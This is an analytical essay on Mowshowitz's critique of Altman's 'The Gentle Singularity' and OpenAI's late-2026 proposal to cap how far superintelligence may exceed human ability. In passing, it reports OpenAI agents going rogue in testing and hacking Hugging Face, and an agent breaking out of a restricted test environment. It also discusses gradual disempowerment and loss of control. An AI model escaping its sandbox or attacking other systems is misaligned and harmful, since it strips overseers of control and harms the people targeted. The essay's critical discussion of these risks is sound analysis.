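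That same month a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Altman wrote afterwards that fear of AI "is justified" but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". The Platformer columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at the rival company Anthropic, objected that Altman had spent a decade stirring up that fear himself. The attack gave Altman an obvious reason to want calmer language, but it happened after he wrote the 2024 and 2025 essays, so it can't explain them.

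Money and politics are the most likely reason for the earlier restraint. In a post about *The Gentle Singularity* that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI commentator Daniel Faggella wrote that he couldn't blame Altman for his message, because "the incentives make it hard to say otherwise". The timing fits this explanation. In 2015 and the years after, talk of extinction helped OpenAI recruit idealistic researchers, but by September 2024 it was planning to become a for-profit company and needed investors. Altman had called for regulation in 2015 and 2023, but Platformer reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for the most advanced AI companies, and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. Vivid warnings of extinction would have made either campaign harder, even though a company can oppose a particular law and still want a better one.

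A writer on the blog Astral Codex Ten foresaw the problem in 2023, in a response to *Planning for AGI and beyond* titled *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. The writer compared Altman's plan to that of an oil company that keeps pumping while promising to do an amazing job on the climate at some indefinite point in the future, and asked whether profits would bias even an honest company towards waiting for a final proof that never comes.

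Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI #16*, arguing that Altman played up the risks when that was useful to him and plays them down now that it is not. This is hard to test, because it can explain any statement Altman makes. Mowshowitz partly admits this. He thinks Altman stayed candid for longer than was good for business, but allows that even this may have helped by keeping employees loyal.

Altman's statements are more informative when they go against OpenAI's financial interest, and he made some like that in September 2026. He told Axios that OpenAI would probably be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". The same month, Fortune reported that he had ruled out taking the company public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. Both could cost OpenAI a lot of money, which counts against the idea that he always plays down the danger for profit. But he was speaking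 after OpenAI's agents had gone rogue during testing and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, when a cheerful essay would have been much harder to defend.

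## Why did Mowshowitz doubt that the singularity would be gentle?

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicts that living through the arrival of superintelligence will probably feel "impressive but manageable". Mowshowitz thanked him for publishing the essay and thought much of it was good, but argued that by default everything will be "not fine". He largely accepted the technical forecast that AI will speed up AI research, robots will build more robots, and superintelligence will follow, but he disagreed about what will happen to people after that.

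### Calm before superintelligence

Altman writes that humanity is close to building superintelligence and that life is still "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Mowshowitz replies that superintelligence would make the world look strange only once it exists. Life would feel ordinary beforehand whether the singularity turned out gentle or violent, so the calm of June 2025 doesn't indicate which one is coming.

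Altman offers better evidence by asking readers to think back to 2020, when the prospect of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded far more dramatic than those five years turned out to be. People did adapt easily to a great deal of progress. But the AI systems they used during that time were less capable than humans at most work, and Mowshowitz worries about what happens when that stops being true.

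He also doubts that people have got used to AI. Although he writes about AI for a living, he hadn't yet found the time to work out everything he could do with OpenAI's o3 model. He thinks busy people pick up a few easy uses and ignore the rest. He attributes the surprisingly low number of AI scams and deepfakes to the same cause, since few people know what the tools can do. If he is right, the calm was partly due to a delay in AI's effects. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes a wave of hacks known or suspected to have been carried out with AI during a series of major technology outages. That fits a delay, although the models had also become much stronger by then.

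### Will people adapt again?

Altman expects people to keep adapting to almost anything, and cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. Mowshowitz answers that nobody can adapt to some changes because, like decapitation, they kill. He adds that people cannot adapt to losing the resources they need to live, and cannot outcompete something sufficiently more capable than they are.

Mowshowitz argues that the industrial revolution is a poor precedent for superintelligence. Machines took over weaving and digging, and people moved into jobs that the machines could not do. The machines made people more capable, and people remained the most capable agents. A superintelligence would be better than people at the new jobs as well as the old ones, so AI would do both. His one exception is work that doesn't count unless a human does it.

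Economists' standard reply, which Altman does not use, is comparative advantage. A person can still earn a living by trading with someone who is better at everything, because the better worker's time is limited and best spent on other work. This would protect human jobs as long as AI was scarce. But Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity, and robots to build more robots. AI labour would then not stay scarce for long, and human wages could fall below the cost of living.

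Mowshowitz never quotes Altman's argument that people care about one another far more than about machines. This is the most serious omission in his quotations, because the essay gives no other reason to expect human work to survive a superintelligence that is better at everything. His exception for work that only a human can do partly overlaps with the argument, but he never asks how much of that work there might be. It could be a lot if people will pay for human teachers, nurses and musicians. Still, the argument doesn't address his larger worry, because a preference for human company might keep people employed without giving them any say over what the AI systems do.

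### The chess example

Altman also predicts that "the merge happens slowly". He doesn't define the merge, but he has just mentioned brain-computer interfaces and people who decide to "plug in". Mowshowitz does not believe that humans and AI will merge, and uses chess to explain why. After computers began to beat humans, a human and a computer working together could still beat a computer alone for a while, but eventually the human added nothing. People now train with chess programs and play without them, because a player who "merged" with a program would just be letting the program play.

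The history roughly matches his account. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mix of humans and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. The stage that Mowshowitz calls brief therefore lasted at least eight years. In the board game Go, computers passed human players much faster. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, note that within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

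Results from experiments outside games are similar. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI at tasks where people were better, but adding a person tended to make the result worse where the AI was better. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) gave doctors difficult decisions about patient care, and those with access to GPT-4 did better than those without it, but no better than GPT-4 did alone. Mowshowitz had made a stronger claim about diagnosis, that a doctor who rejects the AI's opinion is arguably already making things worse.

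These studies tested older models on tasks with answers that researchers could score. Most jobs are messier. The rules of chess fix the goal, but in a company or a hospital somebody has to decide what to aim for, and a person could keep doing that even after they no longer helped carry out the work. This would be a kind of supervision, far from merging, and it would last only if people chose to keep the role when an AI could set better targets.

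Chess supports Altman's argument about caring for other people, because people still play it and watch each other play decades after computers became better at it. But only a small number of people make a living from chess.

### Sentences that Mowshowitz left out

Mowshowitz mocks Altman's remark that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", because people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He points out that people did all of that in 1000 BCE, so Altman is "essentially asserting that people in the 2030s will be alive". He does not quote Altman's next paragraph, which says that in other very important ways the decade is likely to be "wildly different from any time that has come before". The omission makes the joke unfair, since a reader could think that Altman expected little to change. It does not damage the argument, because elsewhere in his reply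 Mowshowitz discusses the drastic changes Altman predicts. The missing paragraph would even have helped him, because in it Altman says that nobody knows how far beyond human intelligence AI can go, "but we are about to find out", and gives no hint that finding out might be dangerous.

Mowshowitz also skips Altman's warning that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, could do a great deal of harm. Anyone who read only the reply would think that Altman first brought up alignment near the end of the essay. But the omission weakens Mowshowitz's criticism only a little, because the warning is about a slightly faulty chatbot that its makers could correct after noticing the problem, not an AI that people can no longer correct.

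Between two passages that he quotes, Mowshowitz leaves out Altman's admission that there will be "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away". This cut is smaller, but it matters more for his summary of the essay's tone, because he then paraphrases the essay as promising wonders, with any downsides easily fixed. Altman expects new wealth to make the job losses bearable, but he does not call them easy to fix. Mowshowitz also reads the essay's closing wish, that humanity may scale "uneventfully through superintelligence", as "don't regulate me". Altman does not discuss regulation there, and he says elsewhere in the essay that society has to set bounds on how people use AI.

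### Solve alignment, then share it

Altman proposes first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably "learn and act towards what we collectively really want over the long-term". He would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without concentrating it in any person, company or country. Users would have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on".

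Mowshowitz calls Altman's plan contradictory because an AI would have to act on what people collectively want in the long run and also leave its user free. If a user asked it to design an app that keeps teenagers scrolling all night, the first aim would require it to refuse and the second would require it to comply. Mowshowitz asks who would decide between them.

The "broad bounds" remove the logical contradiction if Altman wants AI only to respect collective limits. A country can have traffic laws and still let people drive wherever they like, and what people collectively want may well include individual freedom. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had proposed something similar in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted people around the world to set the limits democratically and users to have a great deal of control within them, though they did not yet know how to arrange such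 a vote. But Altman's wording implies that AI should always act towards a collective goal, which would leave users with few choices of their own.

The practical difficulty is harder to resolve, because the limits would have to hold for a superintelligence that is cheap and available to everyone, including people who want to remove those limits. Mowshowitz therefore asks how any solution to alignment could survive wide distribution. He also wonders how sharing superintelligence beyond any one country fits with talk of America winning the race, and why those who held such power would give it away. Altman answers none of these questions. OpenAI has since conceded in *Our principles* that its aims can conflict. It says it can imagine periods when it has to trade away some of its users' empowerment, and others when it must work with governments to solve serious alignment problems before going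 further.

Mowshowitz expects that if Altman did spread power widely, the result would be "inevitable gradual disempowerment", though he doesn't explain the phrase in this reply. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, had already set out the idea. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a practical reason to look after people, even if no AI plots against anyone. People's loss of influence in one area can then weaken them in another, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their money to change the law.

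Wide distribution does not prevent this, because competition would still push the owners to let their AI systems decide more. A single authority could stop the competition, but only by concentrating power in the way Altman's second step rules out. "Inevitable" is still too strong a word, because people could pass laws to protect their role while they still had the power to do so, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk that societies might yet avoid. Mowshowitz himself expects a very rich world to treat its poorer members rather well, though he adds that nothing would force its elite to do so.

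### A misleading example of misalignment

Altman illustrates misalignment with social media feeds, which keep people scrolling by serving their short-term impulses at the expense of what they want in the long term. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, objected to the example because he was most worried that nobody would be able to give a superintelligence any chosen goal. Jeffrey Ladish, who also writes about AI risk, thought Altman wildly optimistic but saw nothing wrong with his alignment target, since anyone who can align an AI to a long-term goal can align it to some goal. Lifland answered that the example still gave the wrong impression.

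Ladish is right about the definition, and Lifland is right about the difficulty. As Mowshowitz points out, the feeds already do what their owners want. The companies know how to make them serve users better and choose not to, so the fault lies in the owners' incentives. The owners of a superintelligence might be unable to make it do what they want, so readers who take the feed as their model will underestimate the problem. Mowshowitz adds that a feed that perfectly matched one person's true preferences might still work against what people want collectively, for instance by being so good that they never went out to make friends.

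Nobody had solved the harder problem of aligning superintelligent AI by the end of 2026. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote on 1 December that he and his colleagues did not think researchers were only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to do it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been franker than Altman was in his essay. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Mowshowitz summarizes Pachocki as saying that alignment is the core problem of AI research and that nobody is prepared for the consequences of what is coming.

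### When silence may be wise

The commentator Matt Yglesias wished that Altman would name the new policies he thought a richer world could consider. Mowshowitz defends Altman for not naming them. He argues that many choices about the future will force people to give up something they hold sacred, and that anyone who takes a side invites attack. The attack will be far worse if it comes before people can see that they have to choose. He calls this a strong argument for saying nothing yet. A reader who commented on his post partly agreed, but thought that Altman was pretending that the trade-offs did not exist.

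Altman put forward policy ideas before the riches arrived. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), OpenAI's 13-page policy paper of April 2026 proposed rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. That gave Yglesias some of what he had asked for within a year. But taxes and working hours are ordinary political subjects, and Mowshowitz was thinking of choices that would offend people far more deeply. He also doubted that people could put off the discussion until after superintelligence, because by then they might be unable to enforce a social contract.

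### The forecasts so far

Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can work out novel insights. That forecast came true in November, when Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The first computer-checked version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Altman also wrote that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, which remains to be seen.

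Mowshowitz had called these predictions bold, but noted that the word "may" heavily hedged them. Altman's success with the 2026 forecast strengthens his claim to know how quickly AI will improve, but not his claim that the change will be gentle. If superintelligence is coming as fast as Altman expected, people have less time to answer Mowshowitz's questions.

### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far a superintelligence's abilities may exceed people's. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Their reason was that even a perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control"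 (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

This is a real change from June 2025, when Altman's plan moved straight from solving alignment to making superintelligence cheap and plentiful. He now accepts that alignment might not be enough, which comes close to Mowshowitz's objection that such an AI would not remain a "mere tool". The statement also acknowledges that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports OpenAI's account of a costly pause in September, when the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after an agent broke out of a restricted test environment. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

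Most of Mowshowitz's other questions remain open. Altman and Brockman leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, much as the 2025 essay left it to set the "broad bounds". Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that did not. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, is too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, since a company that could not demonstrate its safeguards would have to stop. But until somebody can enforce the rule, each company will judge its own safeguards.

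The proposal also does little about gradual disempowerment. An AI doesn't have to be vastly smarter than people to do their jobs or make their decisions, so people could lose most of their influence to systems well below the limit. A limit on intelligence also wouldn't control how quickly AI reached it. Reece contrasts the proposal with a promise that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same day: after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later ones. Amodei's rule addresses speed, which matters more for whether people can adjust, though two weeks is a short delay.

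OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability, p, to each token that actually comes next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, and call it the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

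Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but writes that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system for pacing AI would have to offset. Loss reflects only pretraining, not the later stage of reinforcement learning, where developers train models to solve problems and act as assistants.

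Mowshowitz had called this an obvious problem four days earlier. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he welcomed the figures and urged Anthropic to publish its own, but wrote that perplexity misses "at least half the picture", because in OpenAI's data GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the effect using open-weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities grew about half as fast as they did at the frontier, so a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

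Mowshowitz responded to the Altman and Brockman statement on 3 December in *AI #197* (2026). He called it "an excellent post" and was glad that people had begun to discuss what to do with an aligned superintelligence, but he did not think that rejecting a handover of control to AI was a plan for avoiding one. A day later, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he wrote that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted and have nothing better to offer. He considered every alternative he knew of at least as doomed, except not building superintelligent AI. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future, but in the same statement they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".
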